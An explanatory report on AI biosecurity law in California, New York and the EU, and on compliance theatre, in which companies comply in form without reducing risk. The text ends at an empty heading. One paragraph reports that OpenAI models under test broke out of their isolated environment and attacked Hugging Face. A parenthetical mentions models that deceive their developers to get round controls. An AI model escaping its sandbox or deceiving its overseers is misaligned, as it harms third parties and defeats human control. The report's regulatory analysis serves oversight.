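# Why companies comply unevenly with AI biosecurity rules, and how enforcement can reward substance

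## What the rules require and whom they bind

AI biosecurity rules are meant to keep advanced AI models, and the companies that make DNA to order, from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The AI rules apply to the few firms that train the largest general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union's AI Act covers the same developers. The United States Congress has not passed a comparable law.

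To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs material and the knowledge of what to make and how to make it in a laboratory. An AI model that answers technical questions could supply some of that knowledge. Synthetic DNA, which commercial suppliers make to a customer's specification, could supply some of the material. Governments can therefore impose duties on AI developers and intervene in DNA orders through DNA synthesis screening, in which suppliers check orders and customers before they make anything. Screening grew out of industry pledges and federal policy, and the state AI laws do not cover it.

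In the findings that open the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), California's legislators listed biological attacks, hacking and loss of control as dangers of advanced AI, but offered very little argument about the link between AI and biology. The word "biological" appears three times in the whole statute, according to the archived copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). None of the duties mentions a pathogen, a laboratory experiment or a DNA order, which leaves developers to supply any detail about biological risk.

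The vocabulary is fairly settled. Biological uplift is how much more a person can achieve towards a biological weapon with an AI model than without it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to adding stronger safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse: training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, checking who its users are, and protecting its weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). A developer sets out its tests, thresholds and planned responses in a safety framework, which the American statutes call a frontier AI framework. When it releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, sometimes called a model card, describing that model's abilities, test results and safeguards.

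The legal duties can be sorted into four kinds by what a company must do to satisfy them. A duty to publish requires the company to put a document online. A duty to follow its own document holds the company to promises it wrote itself. A duty to report requires it to send information to an authority. A duty to reach a result specifies an outcome, such as model weights that criminals cannot steal, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Only this last kind can set a level of biological safety from outside the company, and few of the duties are of this kind.

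### California's SB 53

SB 53 places most of its serious duties only on large frontier developers. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

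Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, the first of which is to give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Legislators excluded information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, which builds a rough notion of uplift into the law. They left "expert-level" undefined, so each developer decides for itself whether patient coaching of a novice counts, what success rate is enough, and what to compare it with, at least until a court takes up the question.

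A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics. The important ones for biology are how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, reviews both before deploying a model, and uses outside assessors. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and on a plain reading, a framework with a very high biological threshold still satisfies that wording. Under AGORA's text, a developer that breaks its own framework is liable to a civil penalty. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could relax a threshold before explaining why.

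The second public document is the transparency report, due before or at the moment of release. Every frontier developer must list seven items, none of which concerns danger: its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card containing all this information meets the requirement. Developers may redact for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though this ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable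 and made in good faith.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

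The incident duty is narrower than it sounds. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators cut several categories back to cases that actually result in harm. Theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A biological risk counts once it has materialized and done damage. Suppose a user talks a model into serious help with a weapon and the police arrest him before he hurts anyone: the developer probably has nothing to report. (The one category that needs no injury covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls.)

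In July 2026, in a case outside biology, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The state attorney general later sued under public nuisance and unfair competition law instead, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

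### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly a copy of California's SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to SB 53. The two size tests, the definition of catastrophic risk and the list of framework topics now match almost word for word, but the amended act still differs from California's law in a few places.

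A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. Read literally, this requires a more detailed document but not stronger safety measures. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred, so a company gains little by delaying its formal finding. A developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly.

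New York also creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services, and large developers each pay a share of its costs. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement must give names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the office may ask for more. The office may also write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, a power that no California agency has under SB 53. A later rule could therefore require more about biology than the statute does.

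New York's final RAISE Act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

In the EU, the rules apply to deployed models at a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation group METR. They apply regardless of the developer's revenue, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Article 55 of the AI Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models), report serious incidents and keep the models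 secure. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out specific steps for meeting these requirements, for companies that choose to sign the code.

Signatories must assess and manage four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Unlike the American statutes, the Code addresses how good the testing must be. Evaluators should have adequate staff, computing power and access to the model, which may include a version with minimal guardrails. This matters for biology because testing a model that refuses to answer measures its refusals rather than its knowledge. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless a new model meets the Code's definition of "similarly safe or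 safer".

Each signatory chooses its own security goal, but the goal must at least cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. Signatories must report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Theft of model weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which they must report within five days even if no one has been harmed. For a biologically capable model, this is a large difference from the California and New York rules, because a thief can run stolen weights without the developer's filters or user checks.

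Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's September 2026 list names 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small, and the safety chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models, so the length of the list is a poor guide to biosecurity. xAI signed only the safety chapter, citing its support for AI safety (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). Meta declined to sign any of it, arguing that the Code restricts innovation.

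A company that declines to sign the Code must still meet its duties under the Act. It has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, and Kodama and Chen quote guidelines that suggest a gap analysis against the Code and warn of more requests for information and for access to the model. Signatories have been under the Code since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement was due to start a year later.

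### Which duties set a level of safety

| What the company must do | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Safety framework; transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Safety framework, possibly redacted or in summary |
| Follow its own document | Comply with the framework, including its thresholds and safeguards | The same | Carry out the framework; meet the chosen security goal |
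| Reach a result | None for biological risk | None for biological risk | Mitigate systemic risks; test with adequate access and resources; secure the model against non-state outsiders and insiders |
| Report | Incidents in 15 days or 24 hours; summaries on internal use | Incidents in 72 or 24 hours; summaries on internal use; disclosure statement every two years | Incidents in 2 to 15 days, then follow-up reports |

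Nothing in the two American columns requires a developer to keep biological uplift below a given level, or to withhold a model that exceeds one. The European column comes closer. It requires developers to mitigate the risk, not just document it, and it sets binding minimums for testing and security, though these are loose because they rely heavily on the word "adequate". But neither the Act nor the Code specifies how much uplift is too much.

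The lighter design of the state laws was largely a choice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, traces how the most demanding state bills failed while those that matched existing industry practice became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a respectable case for the lighter design, defending mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A numerical limit on uplift written in 2025 might well be outdated by now. This is a good argument against a fixed number, but a weaker one against a general duty to reduce the risk, which can adapt as the science changes and which European legislators managed to write.

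### One model under each regime

Marlow is an imaginary developer that earned $800 million last year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It plans to release the model in March 2027 in California, New York and the EU, and it has signed the Code's safety chapter. Its own tests show that the model gives beginners some measurable help with laboratory tasks relevant to weapons. Marlow set the biological threshold in its framework above that level.

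For California, Marlow has already posted its framework on its website. On release day, Marlow publishes a system card that summarizes the biological tests, their results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement. It may redact details that would endanger the public. It doesn't need the state's approval to release the model. Because the test result fell below Marlow's own threshold, neither the framework nor the law requires extra safeguards. If the model had crossed the threshold and Marlow had released it without the safeguards its framework promised, Marlow would have broken SB 53.

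In New York, the same framework and system card will probably meet the requirements if the framework is detailed enough. Marlow must also file its disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. Under the current statute, the disclosure statement is the only document Marlow must file before operating in the state, and its listed contents concern who owns the company and where to find it.

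The EU requires the most of Marlow before the release. Marlow must give its own evaluators enough time and proper access, and independent evaluators must also test the model unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Marlow must mitigate the biological risk even though the model is below the threshold in the company's framework. It must also be ready to defend the adequacy of its mitigations to the AI Office, without a numerical target to measure them against.

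If Marlow had instead earned $300 million, its transparency report in California and New York would need only the seven items. Both states would still require it to report incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk. California would also require it to tell employees who handle such risks of their right to report dangers, and forbid it to retaliate against them for doing so. Neither state would require it to test for biological danger or keep a framework. If it had trained the model with 5 × 10^25 operations, neither state law would cover it, whatever its revenue. Either change would leave its European duties intact and the model just as useful to an attacker. Computing power and revenue are stand-ins for danger, and the American size tests do not consider biological ability. The EU can also designate smaller models directly, CSIS notes. California's legislators acknowledged in their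 findings that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

### Where the laws stand, and the federal attempts to override them

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a third frontier law, SB 315, which, unlike the other two, requires outside evaluation. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were at earlier stages in June 2026.

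Federal testing is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a scheme under which companies can give the government access to models before release. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, also has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These arrangements don't replace the state laws, but under a clause in SB 53, the law doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so a single act of Congress could override much of it.

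Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them in several ways. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader to oppose a bill much like SB 53, and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House released a legislative framework in March, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules impliedly preempt some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase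 State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House proposal of June 2026. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers above the same 10^26 threshold. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

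The November 2026 elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won both chambers, and Trahan is reworking the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Someone would then have to decide which rule is stricter, which is easy for reporting deadlines but hard when two safety frameworks are worded differently. On December 2, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Trahan had released only a section-by-section summary, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes.

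## What compliance theatre is and when it pays

A company can satisfy much of the American law with documents it writes about itself, so outsiders need a way to tell whether those documents change anything. Compliance theatre is visible compliance activity that satisfies an observer but does little to reduce the risk the rule is about. The observer may be a regulator, a customer, a journalist or the company's own board. The definition concerns effects rather than motives, so it includes activity that people sincerely believe in. Scholars use the broader term symbolic compliance for adopting policies, offices and reports that signal obedience, whether or not they change conduct.

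### Telling theatre from honest failure

Weak compliance often has an innocent explanation. An OECD paper on regulation (1993) put "failure of understanding" first in its list of the sources of non-compliance, ahead of "collapse of belief". Suppose that Marlow, the imaginary developer, runs biological tests that are too weak to reveal what its model can do. If its scientists have made an honest error, they will change the tests once someone points out the flaw. If Marlow can't hire enough specialists, money and staff would solve the problem, and the company has some reason to admit the shortage. Its scientists may also hold a defensible view of method that other experts reject. They can then explain their choice and say in advance which result would worry them.

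Open defiance is easier to recognize than compliance theatre because the company says it is refusing a duty. Marlow is engaged in theatre if it has learned that its tests can't find the danger but keeps running them because they satisfy someone.

Outsiders rarely know what a company has learned, so they need tests that they can apply from its records and behavior. Three are useful.

- **Did the activity change a decision?** A review that has covered ten models and never delayed, restricted or altered one is suspect, although ten harmless models would leave the same record.
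- **Could it have failed?** Marlow can write down beforehand which result would stop a release and who has the authority to stop it. If nobody can name such a result, or if no foreseeable model could produce it, the activity can't catch anything.
- **Does it track the outcome?** The measured danger should rise when the real danger rises, and fall when safeguards improve.

Tracking the outcome is the hardest of these to check in biology because attacks are rare, and several years could pass without one whether safeguards are excellent or absent. A company has to measure something else, such as how much its model helps a beginner with laboratory work, and then argue that this measure tracks the risk.

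Suppose Marlow appoints a panel of biosecurity experts. If the panel meets after the company has fixed the launch date, reads only a summary and comments on the wording of the system card, it is almost certainly theatre. If instead it gets the model eight weeks before release and has once delayed a launch until engineers repaired a filter, it has changed a decision and was clearly able to return an unfavourable result. Its judgments may still not match the actual danger, because a panel with the power to delay a launch can misjudge the risk.

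### Why organizations keep up appearances

Sociologists wrote about structures kept for show decades before anyone regulated AI. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, wanted to explain why formal bureaucracy kept spreading when researchers repeatedly found a gap between the organization chart and the daily work. The standard explanation was that large operations need departments and procedures to coordinate them efficiently. Meyer and Rowan added legitimacy as a reason. People share strong beliefs about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel office or a safety department, and an organization without these looks negligent. Having them brings support and protection from blame, whether or not they help with the work. One of their examples is No Smoking signs, which an organization needs to avoid a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them.

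These structures then interfere with the work because general rules fit particular jobs badly. Close inspection would only document the misfit, so organizations turn to decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting the actual work diverge from it. Managers leave matters to professionals without checking closely, goals become vague, and data on results are no longer visible. According to Meyer and Rowan, accrediting agencies, trustees and government offices also tend to take credentials and categories at face value, because that is more stable than inspecting. Members of an industry can therefore look alike on paper but differ widely in practice.

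The argument implies that theatre should be most common where outsiders can't judge the product. Meyer and Rowan observe that customers and governments can inspect a car but can't as easily discredit a high school graduate. Judging an AI model's biological safety is more like judging the graduate than inspecting the car. Meyer and Rowan's paper offers a theory with illustrations but no measurements, and they take no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good.

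The law can make appearances even more valuable. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) examined American rules that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance program. Under the federal sentencing guidelines as Krawiec described them, a judge multiplied a base fine by a factor between 0.05 and 4, and an effective program could cut the fine by up to 60 percent. The usual signs of such a program are a written code, training, monitoring, a hotline and a senior officer in charge. A company can copy all of these cheaply, and after a violation a court has trouble telling a copy from a real program. Krawiec expected the rules to deter too little misconduct at companies that fake compliance, and to burden honest companies with needless expense because they must pay for the same visible structures to protect themselves.

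She found only three large studies that tested whether the recommended programs prevent illegal conduct, and none detected a deterrent effect. The most recent compared companies' programs with their violations of workplace safety law. Its one robust finding was that companies with more of the recommended features had more willful and repeat violations, which led the researchers to suspect that the programs were for show. The same correlation would appear if companies in repeated trouble built up their programs in response, so it is poor evidence that programs do harm. The failure to find a benefit in any of the studies is more informative, though three studies are weak support for a general claim.

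Krawiec also notes that only two organizations received the sentencing reduction between 1994 and 2001, so the discount itself can't have saved companies much, yet they adopted programs anyway. In a survey of ethics officers that she cites, 53 percent said the guidelines had a lot of influence on their organization's commitment to ethics. She accepts that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations, but objects that the law rewards the sincere and the cynical alike. California and New York offer AI developers no such discount, but a regulator comparing two well-written safety frameworks has the same difficulty as Krawiec's courts in telling which developer is sincere.

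### Broken promises and useless practices

Until fairly recently, scholars mostly used "decoupling" to mean a gap between policy and practice. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that this was too narrow, because organizations face growing pressure to do what their policies say. They added means–ends decoupling, in which an organization faithfully carries out a practice that doesn't achieve its intended result.

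For Marlow, policy–practice decoupling would mean promising in its framework to test every model before release, then skipping the tests when a deadline is close. Means–ends decoupling would mean running every promised test on time, with competent staff, even though the tests have little to do with what an attacker needs. The difference matters under SB 53 and the RAISE Act because only skipping the tests breaks the framework. A regulator could confirm that Marlow kept every promise and still learn almost nothing about biological risk.

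In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, a study of voluntary sustainability standards, Wijen (2014) argued that means–ends decoupling, in which organisations follow rules without achieving the rules' goals, is especially common where practices, causes and performance are all hard to understand and track. Biosecurity in AI has all three problems. Outsiders see little of a developer's testing, experts disagree about how much a model's advice contributes to a weapon, and nobody can count the attacks that safeguards prevented.

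Means–ends decoupling can begin in good faith. A team may adopt the best test available and discover two years later that it predicts nothing. The decoupling becomes theatre if the company then keeps presenting the test as reassurance.

All this assumes that lawmakers wanted to reduce the risk. Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do policymakers mean what they say*, challenge that assumption, which they regard as standard in decoupling theory. Krawiec had earlier suggested that if Congress mainly wanted to restore investors' confidence after the Enron scandal, cosmetic ethics rules might have been an easy way to do it. Similarly, a company that publishes a polished but empty safety framework may in some cases be giving politicians roughly what they wanted. The law is then partly at fault, but the company's activity is still theatre because it hasn't reduced the risk.

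### The arithmetic of a show

A company that cared only about money would compare what it saves by faking with what it expects to lose. A show pays when:

**cost of real compliance − cost of the show > chance of exposure × (penalty + reputational loss)**

Suppose real compliance would cost Marlow $30 million a year in laboratory studies, specialist staff and delayed releases, while a convincing show of compliance would cost $2 million. Marlow estimates a 5 percent chance of being exposed, which would bring a $1 million penalty and $50 million in damage to its reputation. The show saves $28 million, about eleven times the expected loss of $2.55 million (5 percent of $51 million).

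To reverse this through detection alone, regulators would have to raise the chance of exposure to 28/51, about 55 percent. To do it through punishment alone, they would have to raise the combined loss to $560 million, since 5 percent of that is $28 million. Reputation accounts for $50 million of the loss, so the penalty would have to be $510 million. Raising both allows smaller increases in each. At a 25 percent chance of exposure, a combined loss of $112 million is enough.

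The costs on the left of the inequality matter just as much. If shared testing facilities brought the cost of real compliance down to $12 million, a show of compliance would save only $10 million, and a 20 percent chance of exposure would be about enough to deter it. If regulators demanded evidence so hard to fake that a show cost $25 million, a chance of about 10 percent would be enough. A liability discount of the kind Krawiec criticized makes a show harder to deter. If a court discovered the violation but still mistook the show for an effective program and cut the fine by 60 percent, the $510 million penalty would have to be nearly $1.3 billion to deter as well as before.

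These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, especially the chance of exposure. The model also leaves out several factors that affect the choice.

A company's own stake in avoiding a disaster can help make real compliance worthwhile. Say Marlow is worth $5 billion and an attack traced to its model would destroy it. Real compliance then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by about half a percentage point. That reduction is worth about $25 million a year, and avoiding the expected loss from exposure covers the rest of the cost. It is unknown whether any safeguard achieves a reduction that large. Marlow also can't lose more than it is worth, so its calculation leaves out any harm beyond $5 billion, which falls on other people. Some of the damage would fall on its competitors. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation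 of environmental externalities*, points out that a whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails, which tempts each member to leave the effort to the rest.

Staff conviction also matters. A scientist who joined Marlow to prevent a catastrophe will do real safety work even where theatre would have been enough. If told to fake it, she may resign or talk to a journalist, which makes theatre more expensive and exposure more likely. Other factors left out so far favor theatre. Vague legal language makes a violation harder to prove, and a company that avoids finding out what its model can do leaves less evidence.

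Perhaps the biggest simplification is to treat a company as a single, calculating decision-maker. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. When units responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without anyone planning it. Higher penalties should discourage deliberate faking, but they will do less about a gap that no one in the company chose or has noticed.

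### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The best-known test of an industry program without penalties comes from American chemical companies. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care in October 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent, and an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. Every member had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

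*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes codes structured much like AI safety frameworks. The codes prescribed activities and let each company set its own targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so King and Lenox thought a program to save office paper could have satisfied it. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

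To find out whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including several years before and after the program began. They counted 130 participating firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the amounts at which companies must report a spill. A chemical reportable at one pound counted 5,000 times as heavily as one reportable at 5,000 pounds.

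They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit each year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that figure. They averaged these scores, weighted by facility size, to get a score for each firm. Then they compared how much members and non-members improved each year, controlling for size, visibility and other differences. In some models they also controlled for fixed characteristics of each firm that the data didn't capture.

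Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership had sped up improvement. They suggested that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen" because when every member displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to identify the worst performers, who are then partly protected from blame. This works only while outsiders can't measure performance themselves.

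The result is limited because emissions are only part of what the codes covered, and because a program that also led non-members to improve would look weaker in this comparison than it was. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because they are too rare to reveal much about a company's performance. This problem is worse in biosecurity. The government had at least made chemical companies report their emissions in comparable units. AI developers publish no equivalent data on biological risk, so researchers couldn't repeat the study on them.

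King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry, which also regulated itself, but with the backing of a government agency. The industry's association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had twice disclosed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Safety rules in a university's laboratories

Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Governing the gap*, found a large gap between paper and practice at an institution that was trying hard. They and a team of ethnographers observed an American research university, which they call Eastern, from 2001 to 2007. It had more than 500 laboratories using chemicals, radioactive substances and biological materials. Their finding shows that such a gap is not always a sign of bad faith, though Responsible Care might suggest that it is.

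Eastern had a clean environmental record when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected it for five days in 1999. The inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations, all but one of which both the agency and the university regarded as minor. The serious violation was that Eastern had no uniform practices and no visible line of responsibility. Some laboratories had no accidents, spills or emissions but couldn't show what they did to prevent them. This is the reverse of compliance theatre, because their conduct was apparently safe but they couldn't prove it to an inspector.

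The university agreed to build a management system for environment, health and safety. Its leaders believed in the project and funded it generously. They made scientists responsible for compliance in their own laboratories and hired coordinators to inspect them. The coordinators soon found that their checklists were nearly useless. One item was "Are chemicals stored appropriately when not in use?", without defining appropriate storage or specifying whether "not in use" meant five minutes or a few hours. The university's existing safety specialists offered little help. They had seen many management fads come and go, and one recalled learning to "ignore it until it goes away".

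A dispute about corridors shows how hard it was for the coordinators to know what the rules required. The city required clear exits and main corridors but let inspectors decide what counted as an obstruction. Freezers, bicycles and shelves of running experiments lined the walls. When a coordinator asked a safety specialist how many feet had to be clear, the specialist couldn't give a number because he judged each corridor by its building, occupants and hazards. A city inspector had recently emptied a whole building until he was satisfied, an interruption that can ruin an experiment.

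The coordinators worked out the answers themselves. A senior administrator had set up weekly meetings partly so that they could complain about difficult scientists, but within half an hour of the first one they were exchanging information instead, and they kept doing so for several years. They asked people all over the university how things were done, put the accounts together, and settled on general policies with local exceptions. The senior managers who oversaw the system couldn't see this work, but Huising and Silbey conclude that it kept the laboratories close to compliant, though never perfectly so, and that the formal system could not have done this alone.

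The researchers studied one wealthy university, which they chose for its commitment, so the study can't show how often sincere organizations succeed. It does show that an auditor who counts mismatches between a manual and daily practice will find many even in a well-meaning organization. Three thousand violations at Eastern were weak evidence of danger. An auditor would have learned more by asking what the coordinators did when they found a problem, which is close to asking whether their inspections changed any decisions.

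### Whether a show can become real

Some scholars defend symbolic commitments as a first step. A safety officer appointed for appearances may still take the job seriously, recruit allies and learn what other companies do. Meyer and Rowan allowed for this, writing that the confidence created by ceremony is "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit to a structure also work behind the scenes to make things go well. In AI, a published framework gives employees and journalists a promise to quote back at the company.

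Eastern is decent evidence for this view. Its coordinators began with vague checklists and little authority, but they made the system work. Huising and Silbey name three conditions that such work depended on, however: outside pressure, unscheduled time, and managers who didn't supervise every detail. The EPA had supplied the pressure before the first coordinator arrived. A biosecurity team that rushes every week to finish tests before a launch is under a different kind of pressure and has no unscheduled time.

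Responsible Care fits the optimistic view less well. Members met regularly, shared advice and could shame the laggards, which should have turned paper commitments into real ones, yet King and Lenox found no measurable gain by 1996. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In the same article, Lenox said the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

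King later claimed some credit for the reform. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he says a federal government report credited his work with Lenox with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He is not a neutral source, but it is plausible that the industry tightened its rules because outsiders had measured the program and published an embarrassing result. The effective programs he describes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. They also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum for revising the rules. Responsible Care had forums from its early years, but by the industry's own account, third-party verification of the security program came only after more than a decade.

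## How companies write the standard they are held to

The chemical companies in Responsible Care set their own targets under a shared code, whereas AI developers each wrote their own code. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

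California and New York then required large developers to have a framework, but let the developers decide most of what goes in it. Documents that companies had written to explain themselves became the standard for judging whether they meet a legal duty.

### From a statute to a company document

Marlow, the imaginary developer, has to turn SB 53's requirements into its own framework. Outsiders see little of this work, so any account of it is partly inferred from the published documents.

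Marlow's lawyers probably go first, checking the verb the statute attaches to each of its ten topics. On thresholds, Marlow must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing" the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A page under the heading "Capability thresholds" would satisfy this requirement. The lawyers will also warn that breaking the framework can cost up to $1 million per violation, so a firm promise carries a legal risk that a vague one mostly avoids. They can start from the free template in METR (2025), which is based mainly on the EU Code of Practice and includes sample wording and placeholders. If Marlow wants one document for both continents, it must also meet the Code's stricter terms, which require measurable risk tiers, with at least one above anything the model has reached.

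Safety staff then have to turn "expert-level assistance" into something they can test. They must specify whom the model would have to help, how much, towards what kind of weapon, and compared with what other sources of help. They could defend either a high or a low threshold under the statute. If a model crosses the threshold only when it lets a person without scientific training complete every step alone, almost no model would cross it. If measurable help to a biology graduate with one difficult step is enough, Marlow's current model may already cross it.

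Executives have to follow the policy, so they leave themselves discretion. For example, "We will delay release" becomes "we may consider delaying release, as appropriate". They also decide who interprets the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also interprets the policy. The company needs approval from the board and a separate oversight trust only if its case relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

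Once Marlow publishes the framework, officials and hired reviewers checking the company's compliance will mostly compare its conduct with that document. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year and limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can detect a skipped test, but it would miss means–ends decoupling, in which a company follows its procedures but they don't achieve their purpose.

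A company whose practice departs from its written policy can change either one. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of an early case. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had fallen short of its first policy in several ways, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and said that the delay had produced better tests. Its new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic's reason is plausible and it was candid about the lapse, but it set the new deadline itself after missing the old one.

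### Ambiguous law and required planning

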